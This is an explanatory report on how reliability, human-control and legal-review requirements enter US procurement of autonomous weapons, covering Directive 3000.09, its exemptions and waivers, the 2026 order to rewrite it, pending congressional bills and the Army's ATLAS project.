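# Where safety constraints enter the buying of autonomous weapons

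## How a military need becomes a fielded weapon, and where safety checks apply

Defence procurement, which the US armed forces call acquisition, is the process by which a government turns a military need into equipment that units can use. A commander states a need, staff officers turn it into measurable properties, companies bid, a ministry signs a contract, engineers build the weapon, testers test it, and lawyers and senior officials decide whether it may go to the troops. Most of these decisions produce a document. The US Department of Defense expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapons alone, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

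Three safety constraints matter most when software takes over part of finding and attacking a target. Reliability is how consistently the weapon does what its users intend, and how rarely it fails, in combat-like conditions. Human control is the ability of an operator or commander to decide on, limit or stop the use of force. Legal review examines whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to conduct this review, and the United States does so as a matter of policy.

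### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The usual definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software can still find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and steer the final approach, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The directive also defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets but let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

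Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a given type in a valley is therefore autonomous under the US definition, even though a person chose the type and the valley. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted for the tanks one by one.

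Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how its users intend it to work. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can recognise and track targets and fly a whole mission by themselves, but in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The same hardware could therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how an army sets it up and what it orders its soldiers to do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive. No revised text appears to be public.

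### One munition from first request to software update

In an invented example, a brigade commander reports that enemy jamming cuts the radio link between pilots and their attack drones a few kilometres short of the target, and that most of the drones miss. The brigade wants a loitering munition (a drone that carries a warhead, searches an area and destroys itself in hitting its target) that still works without the link. This request is the demand signal. It takes the form of a statement of need, a page or two long, and army headquarters decides whether to pursue it.

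Two different weapons would meet the need. In a lock-on design, which is semi-autonomous, the operator picks out one tank on a video screen while the link still works, and software steers the munition into that tank after the link fails. In a search design, which is autonomous, the operator draws a box on a map and launches, and the munition attacks whatever it classifies as a tank inside the box. Because jamming blocks any order to stop, nobody can supervise the search design after the link fails.

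Requirements officers at army headquarters choose between the two designs when they write the specification, whether or not they realise it. The specification might call for a range of 40 kilometres, 30 minutes in the air and hits on 80 per cent of moving vehicles under jamming. Adding a requirement that an operator select each target before the attack would rule out the search design. Without that requirement, both designs remain eligible, and the search design may well score better because it can find tanks that no operator has seen.

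The programme office, the team that manages the purchase, then sends the specification to industry in a request for proposals. Companies compete on the criteria in that request. A firm that adds a confirmation step the request doesn't require makes its munition heavier and more expensive, and may lose to a firm that leaves it out. An evaluation panel ranks the bids, a designated official picks the winner and a contracting officer signs the contract. The contract sets the price, the deliveries and the tests that the company must pass before it gets paid. Adding a safety requirement after signature means changing the contract, and the company can charge for the change.

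Formal development begins when a project leaves research and becomes a funded programme to build a weapon. For the largest US programmes, this happens at a decision point called Milestone B, when the official responsible for the programme signs a decision memorandum. For smaller ones, the Department of Defense dates it from the end of an early design review. Under Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials would have to approve the search design before formal development and again before fielding. During development, the company builds the airframe and trains the recognition software on images of vehicles, and the programme office records in design reviews how well the munition meets the specification.

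Test and evaluation includes two kinds of tests. In developmental tests, engineers check the munition against its specification. In operational tests, soldiers use it in conditions like those in combat, with jammers, decoys and civilian vehicles on the range. The reports on both are the main evidence for later decisions about the weapon.

The strength of the evidence in the reports depends on how many times the munition flies. Suppose the specification allows it to attack the wrong object in at most 1 engagement in 100. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 0.99^*n* to be 0.05 or less, which takes 299 flights without an error. A limit of 10 per cent would take 29. Since each flight may use up a munition, programmes rely on simulation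 for much of the evidence, and the reliability of that evidence depends on how realistic the simulated jamming, weather and traffic are.

Military lawyers read the test reports and the plans for using the munition, then write an opinion on whether it could lawfully be used. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, warn against lumping the different checks together as "review". Legal review assesses whether a weapon could be used lawfully, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 assesses whether it satisfies Pentagon policy, and test and evaluation establishes what it can do and its limits. All three draw on much the same evidence, so a thin test programme also weakens the legal opinion and the policy approval.

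After receiving the reports and the opinion, a senior official signs the approval. The army then fields the munition, which means releasing it to units with manuals, training and rules for its use. The US definition of fielding covers prototypes as well as finished products, but excludes testing, exercises and experiments. A unit that receives 50 prototypes "for experimentation" has therefore not fielded them, at least until it takes them to war.

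Some months later the enemy covers its tanks with netting and metal frames, and the munition stops recognising them. The company retrains the software on new images and sends out an update. The programme office may decide alone whether to release it, and the only paperwork may be a test record and a release note. Strictly, the 299 flights were evidence about the old version. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to test changed software to make sure that critical safety features still work. It also requires a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms now differ substantially from the approved ones, but whether a difference is substantial is a matter of judgment. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next.

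### Testable wording and vague wording

A specification can state any of the three constraints as a requirement the weapon can fail or as an aspiration. For reliability, "highly accurate target recognition" is an aspiration, while "no attack on a bus, lorry or ambulance in 299 trials under jamming" is a requirement, because a tester can report that the munition did not meet it. The US directive gives no such figures. It defines failure broadly, to include human error, decoys and jamming as well as broken parts, and calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". If a programme's specification doesn't give a figure for what is acceptable, whoever signs the final approval has to decide, after the munitions have been built.

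Human control is the hardest of the three to define. The American standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. This makes some sense, since a ship's gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile and a munition that circles over a town for half an hour can hardly share one rule about operator input. But testers cannot fail a weapon for an inappropriate level of judgment until someone has defined the phrase in concrete terms for that weapon.

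The directive itself requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The weapon's controls must show clearly what the system is doing and how to switch functions on and off. A programme office can turn these rules into testable requirements. For the hypothetical munition, it might specify that the warhead must stay unarmed until an operator confirms the target, and that the munition must disarm itself after 30 minutes or on leaving the area marked on the map. It might also require an abort button that works within two seconds. That can be tested, but it is worth very little because the army is buying the munition for places where the radio does not work. Control over this weapon therefore has to come before launch, through the choice of target or limits on area, time and type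 of target.

A contract clause stating that the munition "shall comply with applicable law" is vague, because it leaves the company to guess what evidence the lawyers will want to see. Legal compliance can't be reduced to a pass mark, but a programme can still make the legal review a firm condition. The contract can require the company to hand over data on how often the software confuses civilian and military vehicles, and the programme plan can bar fielding until a named legal office has signed an opinion that covers the intended targets and surroundings. The opinion is still a judgment, but anyone with access to the file can check whether it exists and what evidence the lawyers had.

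### Why a late constraint costs more

Requiring an operator to confirm every target takes one line of text at the specification stage. If the army adds that requirement after development, the weapon may need a better radio, a bigger battery to power it and a smaller warhead to offset the added weight, followed by new flight tests, new training and a renegotiated contract. If the company built the search design, the operator may have no screen on which to confirm targets.

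The cost of fixing defects late grows faster with machine learning. Wood and Hamilton argue that when a review begins only once a weapon is ready to deploy, any defect it uncovers forces rework of every version built on the faulty one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to comment while the design is still changing. Companies would decide whether to follow the advice, so the advisers could catch a problem early but could not halt development. The power to reject the weapon would stay with the officials who review it at the end, when rejection is most expensive.

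GAO's findings on immature technology support the same conclusion, although they concern engineering in general rather than safety constraints. GAO found that 18 of 40 US programmes that joined a rapid purchasing route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and programmes on that route have been ending without a weapon fit to field. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) makes 13 recommendations and contrasts Pentagon testing policy with the practices of leading companies, which test repeatedly as they develop a product.

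GAO lists "overly prescriptive requirements" among the reasons American weapons arrive late, and recommends that programmes start with high-level needs and add detail as they learn more. A screen layout specified for the operator in year one, for example, would probably be wrong by year three. But a rule that an operator selects each target can be set at the start, because it determines whether the army is buying a weapon that selects its own targets, and it can stay in place while nearly everything else about the design changes.

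### Purchasing routes

Not every weapon passes through all the stages in order. Since 2020 the United States has had four routes for buying weapons, listed by GAO as major capability, urgent capability, middle tier and software. The Defense Acquisition University's *Selecting and Transitioning Pathways* describes the traditional major capability route as a structured approach that runs from analysis and design through testing to production and support. The largest programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver. The urgent route is for needs that cannot wait, and the Canadian Commercial Corporation's guide for exporters, *What are the U.S. DoW acquisition pathways?*, puts its expected time at under two years. The middle tier is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding within about five years. *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* explains that middle-tier programmes are exempt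 from the joint process through which the armed services normally get their requirements approved. The software route suits products that are released early and revised often. A large programme may use it for part of a weapon, so a munition's airframe and the code that recognises its targets can be bought through separate routes and on separate timetables. Reforms in 2025 and 2026 aim to speed up the whole system.

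A faster route does not in itself remove the safety constraints. The testing rules and the definition of fielding in Directive 3000.09 apply whatever the route. But a faster route leaves less time and gives outsiders fewer chances to read the specification. If bought as an urgent need, the lock-on munition might go from the brigade's complaint to the front in a year, with the operator's role described only in the company's brochure.

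### Five things that can happen to a check

An effective safety check can end in refusal, and the weapon then goes back for changes or the programme stops. There are five possibilities for weapons that reach the troops.

The check may have been met, which means the responsible people looked at evidence and the weapon passed. Or the weapon may have been exempted because a rule places its whole class outside the check. Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, so the lock-on munition would not need that review, but it would still need tests and a legal review.

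A waiver removes a check that would otherwise apply to a particular weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A congressional provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any such waiver within 30 days and give the reasons. A waiver is easier to trace afterwards than an exemption because it has an author and a date, while an exemption requires no decision about the individual weapon except which class it belongs to.

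Officials may also postpone a check and let the work continue without it. The standards behind a check can be put off too. Under Directive 3000.09, weapons that use AI must be consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts still incomplete in April 2026, and that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts that February. A reviewer could therefore find a weapon consistent with the plan while nearly half of the plan's work remained undone. Pressure for speed makes postponement more tempting. A September 2026 memorandum, described in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), directs officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone requests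 as an operational risk.

Last, a check may never have been triggered, because the triggering event did not occur or nobody recognised it. Prototypes can stay in "experiments" for years. A unit can start using a semi-autonomous munition in a way that makes it autonomous, with no purchase or design change to alert a reviewer. The directive forbids this without specific approval, but someone has to notice the new use. The autonomy may also lie outside the munition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a separate weapon system. If it is not counted as one, an army can buy it as an information system, possibly without anyone considering a weapons review.

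### Four questions for any purchase

Four questions apply to a missile, a drone or a contract dispute in any country: at what stage did the constraint enter, who could refuse approval, on what evidence, and what happened when the constraint was missed? The second and third belong together because an official who can refuse will probably sign anyway if there is no test data, and a tester with good data can only write a report unless he also has the power to refuse. The public records of the United States, Britain, Australia, Germany and Ukraine are full enough to answer these questions at least partly.

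China and Russia publish too little about how they buy weapons to support a case of this kind. For example, Russia's V2U is a loitering munition that can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator involved. Just Security notes that the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence. An enemy's account of what a weapon can do doesn't show who in Moscow approved it or what tests were done first.

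## The United States: Directive 3000.09 and its two senior reviews

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon policy of about two dozen pages that binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. A Deputy Secretary of Defense approved it, and because it is not a statute, a later one can replace it without a vote in Congress. For most weapons with autonomous functions, the directive sets ordinary requirements for design, testing and training. For some autonomous weapons it adds the senior review, in which three high officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding.

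The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, or anything that is not a weapon system. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters staff is probably not a weapon system in its own right. If so, neither the directive's testing rules nor its senior review applies to it, however quickly the staff act on its recommendations.

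### The 2012 original and the 2023 revision

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. Paul Scharre, then in the Pentagon's policy office, led the group that drafted it. The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon essentially as the current version does. It exempted a few familiar uses and required senior officials to approve everything else at two points. Those officials were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

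Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the revision on 25 January 2023. Congress had split the acquisition post in two, so the under secretary for research and engineering now signs before formal development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs before fielding. The Vice Chairman replaced the Chairman as a reviewer. The revision also required AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, created a working group to support the reviewers, and added a flow chart to show which weapons need the review.

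Two less obvious changes exempt more weapons from review. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered the defence of crewed platforms and installations. The 2023 text extends it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and to networked weapons located away from the base they protect.

The 2023 revision also dropped a rule about lost communications. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if the link failed, they would not go on to select targets that no operator had chosen. The change may matter little, since a weapon that users intend to behave that way is autonomous by definition and goes to review. But the old rule governed what a design could do when something went wrong, regardless of what users intended.

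### The flow chart and the exemptions

The flow chart starts when someone proposes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modification of one, for formal development or fielding. The weapon goes to senior review only if the answers to all four of the chart's questions are no. Otherwise, it goes through the ordinary acquisition process. If the reviewers withhold approval, the chart ends at a box labeled "Do not develop or field the system."

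A weapon may be exempt from review if an earlier senior approval already covers it or if it is intended only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The semi-autonomous exemption is the widest because it covers most of the guided weapons an army buys, but it applies only if the weapon has no mode intended for autonomous use. A drone that can switch between the two modes needs the review even if every unit expects to leave it on semi-autonomous.

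Another question deals with weapons that protect people. To qualify, a weapon must be operator-supervised, fire at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people), and defend an installation or a platform with personnel on board against a "time-critical" or "saturation" attack. In practice, this means an attack that comes too fast, or in too many pieces, for an operator to approve each shot.

The exemption for defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels is looser than the one for defending crewed ships. It also requires an operator-supervised weapon and materiel targets, but the attack need not be time-critical or a saturation attack. The directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines it broadly as military equipment. On a plain reading, that includes a patrol boat with sailors aboard.

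The remaining exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that finds and jams enemy radars by itself.

The service or agency that wants the weapon answers these questions first, because the directive makes it responsible for submitting any weapon that needs approval. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs the review only when a service or agency asks. Acquisition guidance is supposed to make programmes document why a weapon is exempt, and the directive adds that this "should occur" before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require anyone to show the document to the senior reviewers or to publish it. A programme could therefore misclassify its own weapon, complete the required documentation and field the weapon without senior review.

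### Three weapons on the flow chart

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for incoming missiles, picks out those that threaten the ship and fires, all within seconds. That makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it needs no senior review because the crew can stop it, it shoots at missiles, and it protects a crewed ship from attacks too fast for a person to handle one by one. This exemption depends on the use as much as the hardware, so the same gun would not qualify if the navy wanted it to find and sink small boats around a harbour entrance with no attack under way.

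An anti-ship missile can select a target in a similar way and still count as semi-autonomous. Suppose an operator launches at a group of five enemy warships sailing together, and the missile's seeker selects one of them. The directive gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group, so the missile needs no senior review even though software picked the ship.

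On a long flight, other ships may sail into the area before the missile's seeker switches on. For munitions that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that the seeker finds only the selected targets. A fishing boat that strays into view is therefore a problem for launch procedures and testing, and does not make the missile an autonomous weapon. An order to hit any destroyer of a given class in a strait would make it one, because a class of ship is not a specific group.

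The drone that hunts vehicles on its own meets none of the four exemptions from senior review. It isn't semi-autonomous, because nobody has selected the individual vehicles or a specific group of them. An operator watches by video and can abort the attack, but supervision exempts only defensive weapons. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force doesn't apply either, because the warhead is lethal and kinetic. The drone needs the senior review unless an earlier approval covers it.

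Phalanx is as autonomous as the hunting drone in the technical sense, and it may give its crew less time to think. The two sit apart on the chart because they have different purposes and shoot at different kinds of targets.

### What the officials must verify

The directive lists seven criteria for each review. Before formal development, the officials look mostly at designs and plans, and before fielding, they look at the results of tests and training.

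| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
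| Time and area of attack | The design keeps to the intended limits, or breaks off or gets operator input | Not listed separately |
| Risk to anything that is not a target | The design and the concept of use account for it | Not listed separately |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, and so is a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
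| Operators | Not listed separately | Training is adequate and the controls are readily understandable |
| AI principles | Plans exist to meet them | Deployment and use will meet them |
| Legal review | A preliminary review is complete | A full review is complete |

The weapon needs all three officials' signatures at each review, so any one of them can stop it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment also runs the system that delivers weapons, and so has reasons to want this one delivered. The chief operational tester, the general counsel and the Pentagon's AI office sit on the working group but do not sign. A tester who thinks the evidence is too thin has to persuade one of the three signatories to refuse.

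Two items in the table appear only in the review before formal development. Officials at that review verify that the weapon is designed to keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that its design and planned use account for risks to things that are not targets. At the fielding review, officials see the test results but do not have to verify separately that the finished weapon performs as designed on either point. The general testing rules still require confidence that a weapon stays within its limits, so a careful reviewer would ask about that anyway.

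The criteria contain no figures for acceptable risk. But the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so its drafters evidently expected someone to produce numbers.

### Modified weapons

A weapon that has passed both reviews must go through them again if a change is substantial enough to take it outside what the officials approved. The directive names five kinds of change that may do this: changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, and expected enemy countermeasures. An existing weapon that has never gone through the reviews also needs them if a modification makes it autonomous, unless an exemption applies.

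The expected countermeasures are the most awkward item for a weapon in wartime use. In the example of the tank-hunting munition, the enemy covered its tanks with netting and the company retrained the software, so both the countermeasures and the algorithm have changed. Under a strict reading, that could require two new rounds of signatures for an update that troops at the front want by the end of the week. The old approval would still cover the update under a more generous reading, because the munition still hunts tanks in the same terrain.

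The directive doesn't settle which reading is right, and the programme office has every incentive to prefer the generous one.

Commanders must get specific approval before using a weapon outside the exemptions. This rule is the only safeguard against the missile crew that starts launching at "any destroyer in the strait", because the crew can make that change without an engineer or a contract.

### Research, finished products and urgent need

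The senior review does not cover research before formal development. A laboratory or a company can build an autonomous weapon, fly it and improve it for years without any of the review's signatures, as long as nobody makes it available for operational use. For programmes below the largest category, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, so senior officials examine the design when much of it already exists. They would have little to examine in an early experiment, and reviewing every laboratory project would probably be a formality, but by the time they review a weapon, a general has already seen a prototype work.

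The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon both develops and fields. This implies that a finished product, developed with a company's own money, needs only the review before fielding. Officials would then never formally verify the two design criteria on time and area and on risk to other objects, because those belong to the other review. They might still examine both criteria, but the directive does not require it.

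Any of the three under secretaries, or the Vice Chairman, can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver on grounds of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency. The 2012 version included a sentence barring the waiver from removing the legal review. The 2023 version omits that sentence but limits the waiver to the paragraph that requires the senior approvals and the section on how the review works.

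A waiver therefore leaves the rest of the directive in force. The service must still design the weapon for appropriate human judgment, put it through realistic developmental and operational tests, train its operators and obtain a legal review. The waiver removes only the duty of three senior officials to verify that these things have happened. In wartime, a waiver could leave the service that asked for the weapon to judge whether the testing was realistic enough.

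The directive requires appropriate human judgment "over the use of force". It never uses the phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people assume American policy requires one. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target before launch. The hunting drone would therefore not fail the review merely because nobody approves its individual shots, but its sponsors would have to persuade the officials that the decisions people make beforehand are enough.

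### No public case

According to a public statement in 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, it had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. The Pentagon has since disclosed less. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. The question had practical importance because Replicator was a programme to buy drones in large numbers.

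The count of zero has several possible explanations. The armed forces may not have wanted such a weapon before 2019, when recognition software was worse and radio links were reliable in the wars of the time. Programme managers may have designed their weapons to fit the semi-autonomous exemption to avoid review by three senior officials. In that case the review requirement influenced designs even though no review took place, and a supporter could fairly call it a success. Or managers may have changed only how they described the weapon so that it fit the exemption. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanations are right, because the documents in which programmes explain their exemptions are internal.

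Congress may know more, because the defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects to the directive mainly because it is only a policy, which the officials who wrote it can waive or rewrite. The group also considers "appropriate levels of human judgment" too flexible. It wants binding rules that prohibit both weapons that operate without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive prohibits neither. A weapon that selected people as targets would not qualify for the exemptions for autonomous weapons, so it would go to the senior review, where officials could approve it.

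The policy's best-known defenders helped write it. Scharre led the 2012 drafting, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. In a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they argued that any standard of human control has to make sense for weapons armies already use. Soldiers have long fired munitions they could not call back at targets they could not see.

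Horowitz and Scharre proposed asking whether operators make informed and conscious decisions, whether they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to act lawfully, and whether design, testing and training give them effective control. Requiring a person to approve every shot would prohibit the use of Phalanx in automatic mode, but an exhausted operator who presses "confirm" forty times an hour could still meet the requirement.

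The defenders seem to be right on that last point, and the criteria for the two reviews cover most of what they proposed in 2015. But their case depends on officials applying those criteria to weapons, and there is no public example of this. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument about the weakness of a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and events in 2026 have made its point more pressing.

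### The order to rewrite the directive

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 allowed 90 days, from 5 June to 3 September 2026, for an updated directive. No revised text appears to be public.

The White House also ordered yearly reviews of the directive from then on, to keep up with changes in AI. The update must ensure that the forces adopt AI deliberately and without weakening the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a review that needs six signatures could easily count as one. The policy also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and forbids suppliers from keeping the power to disable systems the forces depend on.

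The memorandum does not use the words "human judgment". Its closest term is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This could be stricter than the 2023 directive for a munition that loses its radio link, because nobody can then monitor or correct it. Whoever drafts the revision will have to decide whether choosing a search area before launch counts as control in this sense. In its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of the memorandum, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that accountability for AI use now rests with the military chain of command, with no role for external regulators.

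Senator Gallego's office (2026) published a letter to the Pentagon dated 12 June, a week after the memorandum. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, was worried that a rushed revision would shorten testing or weaken human judgment. He asked for answers to six questions within two weeks. Some of the questions concerned friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied whether adversaries might provoke accidents with autonomous weapons so that an angry host government would close its bases or airspace to the United States.

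A failure rate measured on a test range does not account for people trying to make the weapon fail in front of cameras. Gallego also asked about software that recommends targets, which the 2023 directive probably does not cover.

The revision has also reopened the dispute over definitions. Just Security argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them, while CSIS wants to count the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system. The definitions determine which weapons the officials review. If a revised glossary treated "tanks of this model inside this box" as a specific target group, the drone that hunts vehicles on its own would become semi-autonomous. The directive would still require the senior review, but very few weapons would need it. The CSIS proposal would instead widen the review to include software that is now treated as an information system.

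### Congress and the defence bill for fiscal 2027

Until now Congress has mostly asked for information. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive. A duty to report waivers, also within 30 days, came later. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions of the act for fiscal 2026. These duties let lawmakers learn of a decision soon after it takes effect but give them no power to block it, and waiver notices do not cover weapons that a programme has classified as exempt.

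In June 2026 several senators tried to go further. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced S. 4682, which would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. Four days later, Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which covers design and safety requirements. The text of another bill, S. 4656, closely follows the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Putting that definition into a statute would stop the Pentagon from changing what counts as autonomous under that law.

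The provisions with the best chance of becoming law are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee put them into its draft for fiscal 2027. They largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions.

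The draft would write the existing review process into law, so that a Secretary of Defense could no longer abolish it by signing a new directive. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the package as covering standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. That store would record near misses and unintended behaviour as well as failures. It would give reviewers evidence about how earlier weapons behaved after approval, which the directive does not provide.

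The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban autonomous lethal force without such judgment and would ban any use of the technology to launch nuclear weapons. The scope of the ban on lethal force depends on what "appropriate" means.

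The Arms Control Association lists more specific duties. Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them and to intervene in or end an attack, have fail-safes for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Testers can check these requirements, but supervision is a problem for the hunting munition under jamming, because no one can supervise a weapon they can't reach. If the supervision requirement applies throughout the flight, it would rule out the kind of weapon armies most want where radios fail. The committee probably did not intend this, because the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

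The draft also relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to establish that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the cut leaves too few people to review test results, the legal duty to test will do little to ensure that the weapons work.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version requires updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, which leaves more of the drafting to the Pentagon than the Senate version does.

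The Senate committee would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon is already preparing one. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for the command to begin work by October 2027, with acquisition powers similar to those of an armed service. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate.

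The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for senior review. It treats other combatant commands as users of weapons rather than buyers. If one of those commands bought its own drones, the directive would still apply, but it would be unclear from the text whether the commander had to submit them for approval.

None of these provisions is law yet. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June and reported it as *S. 4784* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Autonomous weapons had little to do with either vote.

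The defence bill had still not passed by 3 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that day towards combining it with a stopgap spending measure, and that the text of a deal might appear within days. It is not yet known whether the deal will include the Senate's sections on autonomous weapons. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

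## ATLAS: how a US Army request to industry described the human role

The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) was a US Army research project to help the crews of tanks and other armoured vehicles find and attack targets faster. It connected an infrared sensor and recognition software to a touchscreen that points the gun. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover research. ATLAS would probably have been exempt after the research stage too, because an aid that leaves the choice of target to the operator is semi-autonomous. The Army's description of what it wanted was therefore the main place to define the operator's role.

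### The demand and the 2019 notice

In an Abrams tank, the commander looks for threats, picks one and can swing the turret towards it. The gunner then centres the target in the sight, chooses the cannon or the machine gun, enters the ammunition type into the ballistic computer, measures the range with a laser and shoots. The crew repeats these steps for the next target. According to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020), senior leaders thought crews still worked much as they had 30 to 45 years earlier, and challenged two Army research centres, one for sensors and one for armaments, to improve on that.

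The Army had a good tactical reason to value speed, and the project's slogan was "time is a weapon". Breaking Defense (2020) notes that in past tank battles, the side that saw the other and fired first usually survived.

In February 2019 the Army posted a notice to industry. Inside Defense reported that the notice invited companies to Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on 12 and 13 March and asked for white papers on image processing, data collection, fire control, imaging sensors and fitting the equipment into vehicles. The Army wanted to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. It also wanted to "develop autonomous target acquisition technology", according to Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program*.

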